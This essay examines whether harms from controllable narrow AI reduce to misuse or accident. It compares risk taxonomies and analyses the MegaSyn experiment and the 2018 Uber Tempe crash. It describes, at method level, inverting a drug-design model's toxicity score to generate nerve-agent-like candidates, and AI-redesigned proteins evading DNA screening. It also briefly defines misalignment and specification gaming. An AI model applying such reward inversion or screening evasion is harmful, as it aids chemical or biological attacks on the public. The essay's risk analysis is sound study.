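# Misuse and accident risk from controllable, narrow AI systems

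## What is meant by misuse, accident and a controllable narrow system

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often divide them into misuse, in which somebody uses an AI system to do harm on purpose, and accidents, in which nobody involved intended the harm. A common argument is that these two categories cover every risk from a system that does one limited job as instructed. A program that chooses delivery routes or scores X-ray images has no plans of its own, so if it plays a part in a disaster, somebody must have wanted the disaster or made a mistake. On this view, the system adds no danger of its own, and an investigator can trace responsibility to the developer (the organisation that built the system), the deployer (the organisation that put it to use) or the operator (the person running or supervising it at the time).

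Much of the argument's appeal depends on its vocabulary, and several of the words have more than one meaning in current use.

### Narrow systems and controllable systems

A narrow system does one bounded kind of task, such as filtering spam from an email account. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of ranking web search results, classifying animal species and playing chess. By contrast, a general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can do many kinds of task, including ones its developer did not plan for.

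The line between narrow and general-purpose AI is not always clear. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose AI because researchers can adapt such models to other tasks, such as finding the sites where small molecules bind to a protein. So whether a system is narrow depends partly on what other people can adapt it to do, not only on the purpose its developer built it for.

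A controllable system follows its instructions and specification predictably enough that a person can direct or stop it. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner is controllable if it stays in the rooms its owner has marked and stops when someone presses a button. A system can follow its specification without a person being able to direct or stop it, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a system might follow its specification but cause harm within half a second, before anyone could press a stop button.

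A narrow system is not necessarily controllable. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes a hypothetical lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower and adjusts its own settings. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The lift does only one job, but its manufacturer could not have predicted this behaviour.

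### Misuse, accident and structural risk

A swindler who clones a grandson's voice to trick a pensioner out of her savings is misusing a speech program. If a navigation app sends a driver into floodwater because nobody had marked the road as closed, that is an accident. An accident can still be someone's fault, and in this case somebody may well have been careless about the map. Some people dislike the word "accident" because it can suggest that nobody is to blame.

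Suppose several competing navigation apps all recommend the same shortcut through a residential street. Each app's advice is sensible and the drivers behave reasonably, but the extra traffic makes the street dangerous for the children who live there. The street would still be dangerous if one driver stayed on the main road, and a company that dropped the shortcut would lose customers to a rival. This is structural risk, which arises from incentives and interactions and would remain if any one person acted differently.

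Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), who discuss all three ideas in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, reported that dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents had become the prevailing approach in the field. They thought the division useful but badly incomplete. They describe misuse risk as the possibility that people use AI unethically, most clearly when they use it maliciously. Accident risk involves harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that collides with something because its software misinterpreted its surroundings.

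Misuse depends on what a person wanted, while accident, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe define it, depends on how the system behaved. Harm can therefore fall under neither definition if the system behaves as intended and nobody wanted the outcome. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of the European railway network in 1914. On one prominent reading of the origins of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilising their armies, which contributed to the outbreak and scale of a war made up largely of defensive decisions. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the case is stronger evidence that such harm is possible than that it is common.

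Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main complaint about the categories of misuse and accident is that they direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that went wrong. Policy then concentrates on that step too, through ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment of the guilty. Both categories rest on the assumption that changing one agent, by giving a criminal less access or an engineer more patience, would significantly reduce the chance of harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that in many situations it would hardly affect that chance. They compare such situations to an avalanche, where asking what made the slope so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

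Their AI example comes from nuclear strategy. Better data processing might let one state track another's missiles and submarines. A government that feared losing its deterrent would then have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, and the resulting war need not involve any AI system. They leave open how plausible this is. Competition also influences how AI is designed. They quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the US would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from operating at machine speed.

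Zwetsloot and Dafoe present the structural perspective as a complement to the misuse and accident categories. People who ignore warnings are still responsible for the harm they cause, even when structural conditions made that harm more likely.

### How later authors divide the risks

Bengio and colleagues also use three categories, which they apply only to general-purpose AI: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. A malfunction is a failure to operate as the developer or user intended. Malfunctions range from a chatbot making up facts to "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. Systemic risks arise from how AI changes human behaviour, organisations and society, for example by displacing workers.

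At Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, use four areas. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. They have in mind a system that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, though they say that the four areas apply to AI in general.)

- **Misuse:** the user intentionally instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
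- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm through a short run of outputs without knowing that it will. An AI agent in charge of a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it was unaware that the line needed maintenance.
- **Structural risks:** harm comes from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented it.

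The difference between misalignment and a mistake depends on the word "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues define very broadly. They say a system "knows" about any factor that is present in the system or its training and that the system could in principle predict. By this definition, a loan-scoring program that marks down applicants from a minority group is misaligned, even though it is narrow and nobody would say it has a goal. An AI that jokes about death to someone it doesn't know is at a funeral has made a mistake, because the relevant fact lay outside the system. A stricter and more intuitive usage applies "misalignment" only to a system that pursues aims its developer and users did not intend. Under that usage, the loan program is a badly built tool, and the harm it does is an accident.

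Shah and colleagues are not very worried about mistakes. Without an adversary, they expect testing and other standard safety engineering to work about as well against AI errors as against human ones. They find severe harm from mistakes most plausible in research that produces dangerous technologies and in military use, where competition may push people to deploy AI despite the risks.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, sorts risks by who or what bears primary responsibility. It notes that in misuse the AI system may work exactly as designed. The chapter has no separate category for accidents. It treats them, like competitive pressure and corporate indifference, as factors that make every other kind of risk more likely and more severe.

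| | Somebody wants the harm | The system pursues unintended aims | The system fails, or lacks information | Incentives and interactions produce the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse | Accident | Accident | Structural |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use | Malfunction | Malfunction | Systemic |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse | Misalignment | Mistake | Structural |
| Grey and Segerie | Misuse | Misalignment | Amplifier of other risks | Systemic |

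Real events may not fit neatly into the table's columns. Shah and colleagues warn that their risk areas can overlap and don't cover every risk, and Grey and Segerie cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks in which many fitted no single category. Still, misuse is a stable category across the table, while successive authors have split, renamed or demoted accidents. The argument is therefore likely to be weaker for accidents than for misuse.

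### Two words that change their meaning

In AI policy, misuse means malicious use. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define it as the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes, explicitly excluding accidents and incompetent use. They concede that people will disagree about which outcomes are harmful, which makes "misuse" a political word. Anderljung and Hazell's definition covers a government that persecutes a minority with surveillance software. Shah and colleagues require the use to go against the developer's intent, so their definition would exclude a government that wrote the software for that purpose.

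In product law, misuse does not require intent to harm. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which *Article 3* defines as use that departs from the system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. For example, a nurse who is trying to help a baby might photograph its rash with an app that the developer intended only for adults. She may have misused the app under product law, but Anderljung and Hazell would not count any resulting harm as misuse. Below, "misuse" means use by someone who intends harm, unless otherwise stated.

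"Operator" is even more ambiguous. It ordinarily means the person at the controls. The AI Act applies the word to the provider (its term for the developer), the product manufacturer, the deployer, the importer, the distributor and the provider's authorised representative. Companies that sell access to AI models may use it in a third way. For example, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, uses "operators" for the businesses and developers that build on Anthropic's programming interface, as distinct from the end users.

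From here on, "operator" has its ordinary meaning, because that is the sense that matters when asking who could have stopped an event. If a bank builds a customer-service assistant on Claude, the operator in this sense is the employee who watches the conversations and can step in. Anthropic uses the word for the bank, and under the AI Act both the bank and Anthropic are operators. A private motorist who uses an AI system on a family outing is an operator in the ordinary sense but not under the Act, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

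### The argument in steps

With the terms fixed, the argument runs as follows.

1. A controllable narrow system does only what people have told it to do, within a bounded domain.
2. It has no aims of its own.
3. Therefore every harm in which it plays a part traces to a human purpose or a human error.

This view discourages people from blaming a machine for decisions they made themselves, and it is plainly right for most tools.

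But "told" in step 1 can refer to the letter of the instructions or to what people meant by them. Grey and Segerie describe specification gaming, in which a system satisfies its formal objective in a way that defeats the purpose behind it. Such a system works exactly as programmed but does something nobody asked for in the ordinary sense. A defender can fairly reply that whoever wrote the objective made an error. But if every instruction that turns out badly counts as an error after the fact, step 3 can never be false and no longer gives any guidance on what to do differently.

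To reach step 3, the argument also needs the unstated premise that harm comes only from a system's aims, human purposes or human errors. Bad luck is one possible counterexample. Another is the railways of 1914, where reasonable decisions may have combined into a disaster.

Even if step 3 is true, the system may still add danger. Risk analysts use the term marginal risk for how much releasing a system raises risk above the level existing technologies already pose. Shah and colleagues observe that one person can use a car as a weapon today and may be able to use a fleet of them in the future. The purpose would be entirely human in both cases, but the amount of harm would depend on the technology.

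### The traditional rule of responsibility

Tracing a harm to people does not settle which of them is responsible. To decide that, the argument uses an older rule about machines, which Matthias states in order to ask whether it still holds for machines that learn. The rule starts from the condition that we can justly hold someone responsible only if she had suitable control, meaning that she knew the relevant facts, could decide freely and had real alternatives.

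Applied to machines, the condition makes the operator responsible for the consequences while a machine works to its manufacturer's specification, and the manufacturer responsible if it does not. The operating manual sets out what the machine will do in response to each action, so the operator can handle it predictably and according to her own decisions. In Matthias's account, the manufacturer transfers control to the operator through the manual, and responsibility with it. By starting the machine in accordance with the specification, the operator signals that she accepts this transfer.

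The manual does not have to be written down. Matthias's example is a candle, which everyone in a given society knows how to use. If a man burns his house down with a properly working candle, he is fully responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode and the man had no control over it.

The rule has a third outcome that the numbered argument lacks. Matthias imagines a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control. A sandstorm blocks the view, radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. We would not blame the technician, whose control was too weak, and Matthias's answer to who is responsible instead is: nobody. Society bears the cost collectively, for instance through taxes or insurance. This vehicle learns nothing and has no aims. Its loss is a harm without a purpose or an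 obvious error behind it, which is trouble for step 3 before any question of sophisticated AI comes up. (Matthias goes on to argue that learning machines make such cases far more common, and he calls the result a responsibility gap.)

The rule gives a fair answer only if the specification describes what the machine will really do, and the operator understands it and has time to act on it. With AI systems, any of these conditions can fail. It may even be unclear what counts as the manual. In the European Commission's text of the AI Act, a system's intended purpose depends on the instructions for use, the technical documentation, and the provider's sales materials and promotional statements, and an advertisement can promise more than the instructions allow. The rule also covers only the manufacturer and the operator, and a hospital that buys a diagnostic program, sets its alarm threshold and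 decides how many staff will watch it is neither.

### Five questions for any case

Whether the argument survives contact with real events is a matter of detail, and five questions bring out the details that count.

1. **What had people told the system to do?** The answer includes its specification and settings as well as the instruction of the moment, and these may conflict.
2. **Did it do that?** A yes points, under the traditional rule, to the operator. A no points to the developer.
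3. **Did anyone want the harm?** If so, the case is misuse, however faithfully the system worked. If not, it is an accident or a structural failure, or some of both.
4. **Who could have prevented it?** This means people with enough knowledge, authority and time to have changed the outcome. There may be several of them, or none.
5. **Whom did courts, regulators or employers hold responsible?** If the argument is sound, these should largely be the people who could have prevented the harm. Where they are not, either the institutions went wrong or the harm was harder to trace than the argument allows.

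## A drug-design program asked for poisons, 2021

In 2020 Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against chemical and biological weapons, invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to give a talk at a conference on those weapons about how AI software for drug discovery might be misused. The company, based in Raleigh, North Carolina, looks for drugs against rare and infectious diseases. Its chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, decided to find out by trying to misuse their own program.

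The program, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules and scores them with models that predict what each one would do in the body. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022), in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, explain that a molecule normally gains points for predicted activity against a disease target and loses points for predicted toxicity. For the experiment, they reversed the second rule, so toxicity earned points too, and steered the search towards compounds like the nerve agent VX, a few milligrams of which can kill a person. In less than six hours, the program produced 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. They included VX itself, other known chemical weapons, and many new molecules predicted to be more toxic than the known ones.

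The software had worked normally. In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Urbina said of the run, "It wasn't any different from something we had done before." The company had already used MegaSyn to look for drugs that act on the same protein as VX, because such drugs can help people with Alzheimer's disease. A program has to recognise poisons to steer away from them, and it can use the same ability to find them when its goal is reversed.

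The traditional rule about machines makes this an easy case. The program worked to specification, so its users would be responsible for whatever followed. Nobody wanted any harm, so the experiment was not itself misuse, but a poisoner who gave the same instruction would have got the same list. The rule assigns responsibility, but it doesn't ensure that anyone foresees the danger. Urbina and colleagues had spent decades using computers to improve health, and had worked on Ebola and neurotoxins, yet they wrote that the idea of someone misusing their trade "had never previously struck" them.

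Urbina and Ekins did not narrow the list any further by computer, and they did not make or test any of the molecules. The presence of VX and the other known agents on the list suggests that the scoring was roughly right, but anyone could already have looked those up. Only the new molecules might give an attacker something extra, and nobody has checked whether they are as poisonous as the software predicted.

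The authors withheld details of their approach. According to later slides by Ekins, the journal's editor and reviewers then cut more of them, and publication took five months. The paper led to briefings at the White House and a call from the FBI. Ekins still asks in the slides whether the work should have happened at all.

### One step among several

Anderljung and Hazell, who use the experiment as a case study, describe misuse as a chain of events. Someone must acquire the necessary capabilities, including some unrelated to AI, then carry out the misuse, and its effects must reach the victims. They point out that the ability to design new toxins is a problem only if someone can also produce and distribute them.

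This can be written as a product. If an attack has several steps, and each must succeed for the next to matter, then:

chance of success = chance of step 1 × chance of step 2 × … × chance of the last step

Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. The danger that a tool adds is then:

added expected harm = attempts × (chance with the tool − chance without it) × harm per success

The table gives an example in which **all the numbers are invented** and describe no real weapon. Suppose that 20 groups attempt an attack and each successful attack kills 1,000 people.

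| | No AI tool | Design tool | Laboratory assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose an agent | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Obtain the materials | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Make the agent | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Deliver it | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **All four steps** | **0.001** | **0.00125** | **0.002** |
| **Expected deaths** | **20** | **25** | **40** |

The design tool adds five expected deaths by making its step certain to succeed, while the assistant adds 20 even though its step still succeeds only one time in five. The number of added deaths depends on the proportion by which a step's chance of success rises, and a step that usually succeeds anyway has little room to improve. This is the best reason to think that MegaSyn's list changed little, since effective poisons are already public knowledge and choosing one was probably never what held poisoners back.

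A tool could increase the risk further in three ways. If it helps at several steps, the gains multiply, so doubling the chance of success at three steps raises the overall chance eightfold. It might also increase the number of attempts by making an attack look easier than it is. Finally, it might increase the harm per success, which the simple formula holds fixed. If the design tool in the example left the chance of success at every step unchanged but produced an agent that killed 5,000 people instead of 1,000, expected deaths would rise from 20 to 100, a far larger increase than the assistant caused.

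Every death in the table is still caused by a person who wanted it, as is commonly argued, but the number of deaths depends on which software that person had.

History is a better guide than computer science to how low the real chances are. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had shown "time and again" that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice. The usual example is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose lead scientist had a doctorate in virology and access to relevant protocols but still failed to turn anthrax into a weapon. Elana Fertig, a quantitative scientist at Johns Hopkins, thought that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up weapons development. Neither of them had numbers to put into the formula, and nobody else seems to have good ones.

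### Experts and novices

Different kinds of AI tool affect different terms of the formula. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, considers biology, where the stakes may be higher than in chemistry because some agents spread from person to person. He argues that specialised tools, which learn from biological data and help to design proteins or other agents, extend what sophisticated groups can do and so raise the harm per success. General assistants built on language models give more people access to existing knowledge, which raises the chance of success for novices and perhaps the number who try. Sandbrink stressed that most of these risks were still speculative.

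MegaSyn belongs with the specialised tools, although it works with chemicals, because its users were professionals who knew what to ask of it and how to interpret its output. A novice with the same list of 40,000 chemical structures would not have known what to do with them.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether general assistants help novices with laboratory work. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the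 safety classifiers switched off.

Only 4 of the 77 people with the models (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference well within chance. The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In growing cells, 68.8% of model users succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Model users were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that a model multiplies a novice's chance of succeeding at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

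The trial supports the narrow conclusion that, in mid-2025, a chatbot did not turn a typical beginner into a competent virologist within eight weeks. It does not prove that assistants don't matter. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of roughly 19% and 40%, and with the rates they got, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and they warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. The models are now well over a year old.

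Other evidence points to larger effects. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) review a study of eight sets of computer-based tasks in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They conclude that AI does help, but mainly with digital work. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) had made the stronger claim that existing models could already guide a motivated user through developing a biological weapon.

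Sandbrink expected his two categories to merge as language models learned to operate the specialised tools, and this has begun. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an industry paper, cites evaluations in which AI agents chose and ran several biological tools, at least for the initial tasks. The protection a specialised tool gets from being hard to use is therefore likely to weaken, even if its developer never changes the code.

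### How exposed the tools are

Bengio and colleagues report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools had high misuse potential. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, meaning that anyone could download and alter them. Only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguard. These figures come from two separate studies, which support weaker or different claims than the figures suggest here.

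The 23% comes from the Global Risk Index, which the research organisation RAND produced with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, 13 of 57 tools received a "Red" rating and another 15 were "Amber". The team began with 1,131 tools and shortlisted those at the frontier of eight fields (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). The 23% does not apply to biological AI tools in general, because the 57 were chosen for being unusually capable.

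The 61.5% comes from the same index and represents eight of 13 tools, too few to justify the decimal point. The rating also seems to have considered a tool's availability as well as its capabilities, so some of the openness may result from how the tools were rated. More tellingly, Chan and colleagues report from the index that a tool's dangerous capabilities bore no relation to how accessible it was. Developers were apparently not restricting access to the riskier tools any more than to the harmless ones.

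The 3% probably comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, though the match is not exact. Villalobos and Atanasov, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025), counted "over 360" biological models, of which fewer than 3% had safeguards such as filtered training data or limits on access. Epoch AI's newer *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, and 3.2% of them have a documented safeguard. The share is 95% among the leading general-purpose language models in the database and 1.4% among all the other models.

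Many of the unprotected models could not help anyone do much harm, and the count would not include safeguards that no paper mentions. But a documented safeguard may not work. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Chan and colleagues recount that other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training the model further. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), it can't take them back or monitor what people do with them.

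### Where to put the defences

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that most efforts to prevent misuse by making the model itself safe are misdirected, because the model lacks information about the context of its use. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketing department or a swindler. They therefore think defences belong mainly downstream, at the points where someone would have to carry out a harmful plan, such as email filters and firms that make DNA to order.

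The point is even stronger for biological models, because many of them take only DNA or protein sequences as input, so there is no written request to refuse. The formula gives another reason to place safeguards downstream of the model. A check on materials lowers the chance of success for every attacker who needs to buy them, including those who have never used AI, whereas a restriction on a design program affects only the people who would have used it.

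But MegaSyn is an awkward example for Narayanan and Kapoor, because the missing context may not matter very much for a narrow system whose dangerous outputs are measurable. The program itself predicts toxicity, so a filter would not need information about who was asking or why. Anderljung and Hazell propose that developers keep drug-design models on their own servers, block any output above a set level of toxicity, and log who generated what. Researchers with a good reason to study poisons, such as people developing antidotes, could apply for approval. Urbina and Ekins suggested similar controls themselves, including a waiting list while the developer checks a user's credentials.

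Any such restriction also blocks some honest work. Anderljung and Hazell suggest weighing the two by multiplying a pair of ratios:

value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of legitimate uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught) × (effect on a misuse caught ÷ effect on a use caught)

If the product is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than it costs. To take invented numbers again, suppose that one use in 100,000 is a misuse, but that a misuse does a million times as much harm as a legitimate use does good. The value ratio is 10. A filter that stops half the misuses and 2% of the legitimate uses, with the same effect on each, has a targetedness ratio of 25, and the product is 250. Now apply an equally accurate filter to marketing emails, where one use in 1,000 is a fraud that does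 ten times as much harm as an honest email does good. The product is 0.25, and the filter isn't worth having. This may be why the case for restriction persuades more people when the subject is nerve agents than when it is spam. (At the far end are apps with hardly any legitimate use, such as those that undress people in photographs, which some governments simply ban.)

A skilled chemist denied access to MegaSyn could probably assemble a substitute, because the company built it with public data and software. Anderljung and Hazell argue that restricting access is still worthwhile because it reduces the number of people who can do harm, but they concede that controls on chemicals and synthesis companies are likely to matter more. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought regulating the software could be premature until somebody showed that it made weapons easier to develop.

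Downstream checks also have gaps. DNA screening would do nothing about VX, which contains no DNA; the corresponding controls are the Chemical Weapons Convention and the rules on selling the ingredients. For biological agents, Sandbrink called for mandatory screening of DNA orders, which companies were then doing voluntarily. Much of that screening compares orders with known hazards, and design tools can produce things that don't resemble any of them. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins got past the screening software. The study's researchers disclosed the problem, and updated software caught far more of the redesigned proteins. Users could also bypass the companies by making DNA on small machines in their own laboratories.

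That interaction is the best argument for restricting some tools at the source. If a tool only helps people find agents that are already on the lists, a well-run check at the supplier will remove most of the risk it adds. If it designs agents that the lists would miss, it both weakens that check and raises the harm from each successful attempt, so limiting who can use it is much easier to justify. By that standard, most of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's database could stay open.

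Restricting access is also not an option for every tool. Steph Guerra, the lead author of a RAND plan for "mutually reinforcing" layers of protection, told Axios for *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that many of the pharmaceutical industry's tools and data are proprietary, and so already restricted. She was more worried about open-source tools, including those from universities and research institutes. A waiting list would come too late for the eight high-risk tools that were already fully open when RAND and its partner rated them, leaving only downstream defences.

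## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with experimental driving software and was testing it on an 11.2-mile loop through the city. Rafaela Vasquez, employed by Uber to take over in an emergency, was in the driver's seat. Nobody intended Herzberg's death, so it counts as an accident, and if the common argument is right, it should trace to somebody's error.

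The software was narrow and controllable. It could drive only on routes that Uber had mapped in advance, and Uber limited it to 45 mph and ruled out driving in heavy rain and snow. Vasquez could switch it off at any moment by braking, steering or accelerating. Uber was both the developer and the deployer, since it had built the system, decided to test it in public and hired the person supervising it.

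### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
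|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
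| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the software holds off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez turns the wheel |

The car was already slowing for a right turn at the next junction. The software never braked hard for Herzberg, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

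The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, which was its most obvious malfunction, but its errors in predicting her path came largely from rules that Uber had written. It predicted an object's path from its past positions and from what objects of that class usually do. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the past positions, so it treated Herzberg as a new, stationary object. When the class stayed the same long enough to show movement, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Neither prediction put her in front of the car, although she was walking towards its path.

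Uber had also not programmed the software to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk. It had prepared its operators for such crossings, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing that way.

The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then responded as Uber had designed it to. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 0.71 g (71% of the acceleration due to gravity) or for braking that came on very abruptly. Because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily, the software held off braking for one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard. The delay also gave the operator a chance to take over, but the software did not alert her to do so. If braking within Uber's limits could still prevent a collision after that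 second, the software would brake as hard as those limits allowed. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. Vasquez got her first warning 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

Those limits belonged to Uber's software, and the car itself could do better. Police found that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. The distance a car needs to stop is:

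stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

Stopping from 43.2 mph takes about 21 metres at 0.92 g and 27 metres at 0.71 g. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the software recognised the emergency. Full braking then might just have stopped the car in time, and would at least have made the impact much slower. Uber's software could not have come close to stopping in time, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, and the software would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach 0.71 g.

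The traditional rule about machines fits this case poorly because the car worked only partly to specification. It failed to recognise a pedestrian, but then operated as designed, leaving Vasquez to handle the emergency.

### The protections Uber had removed

A standard XC90 warns its driver of pedestrians and brakes for them automatically, but Uber disabled this system whenever its own software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and because the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's if they conflicted.

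Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, varying how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was evaluating its own product, and the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, found something similar on a closed course, where a standard XC90 either missed a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

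Uber had also cut the number of employees in each test car from two to one in the autumn of 2017. Until then, one employee sat ready to take over the driving, and another in the passenger seat noted the software's behaviour on a laptop. Uber then introduced a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat. This let Uber put more cars on the road. The second employee had mainly taken notes, but the NTSB pointed out that another person in the car might have spotted a hazard or reminded the driver to watch for one.

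That left Vasquez to watch the road, and Uber had little idea whether she was doing so. A camera filmed her, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, and the head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also served as safety manager.

Uber had received at least one internal warning. Sherman (2018), in *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality*, describes a leaked email in which Robbie Miller, a manager, told Uber's leadership that the test cars were having frequent accidents. The NTSB's count looks milder, because another vehicle hit Uber's in 33 of the 37 crashes and incidents in the 18 months before Herzberg's death.

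### Automation complacency

People who supervise a machine that usually works tend to stop paying attention to it. Researchers call this automation complacency, and the NTSB cites studies that found it in simulated industrial plants, air traffic control and aviation crashes. People are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare, so improving a machine can make its supervisor less likely to catch the failures that remain. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, cites similar research on pilots, whose awareness generally falls as automation increases. Their skills also fade when the automation does the flying, so they are less prepared when they have to take over.

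Vasquez had completed the loop 73 times with the software driving, a total of about 800 miles. While the car was moving on public roads on the night of the crash, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same section of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Records from a video service show that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip.

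The NTSB called the operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", which is plausible but hard to establish from one person's behaviour. According to the NTSB, she put her phone in the console before the drive began, and Uber had a rule against using one. Her phone use looks more like a decision than a gradual loss of attention, though complacency may explain why the decision seemed safe to her. The behaviour of Uber's other operators is stronger evidence of a general problem. In the 11 months to February 2018, Uber's infrequent checks of the recordings caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine.

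Uber's cars were also less reliable than the research on complacency might lead one to expect. Business Insider relayed a report that they struggled to average 13 miles between operator interventions, while Waymo, a rival, reported more than 5,500. An operator on the Tempe loop might therefore have had to step in about once a lap, which ought to keep a person fairly alert. Perhaps the interventions were mostly for minor problems, and operators came to think the car's mistakes were harmless.

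### Who took the blame

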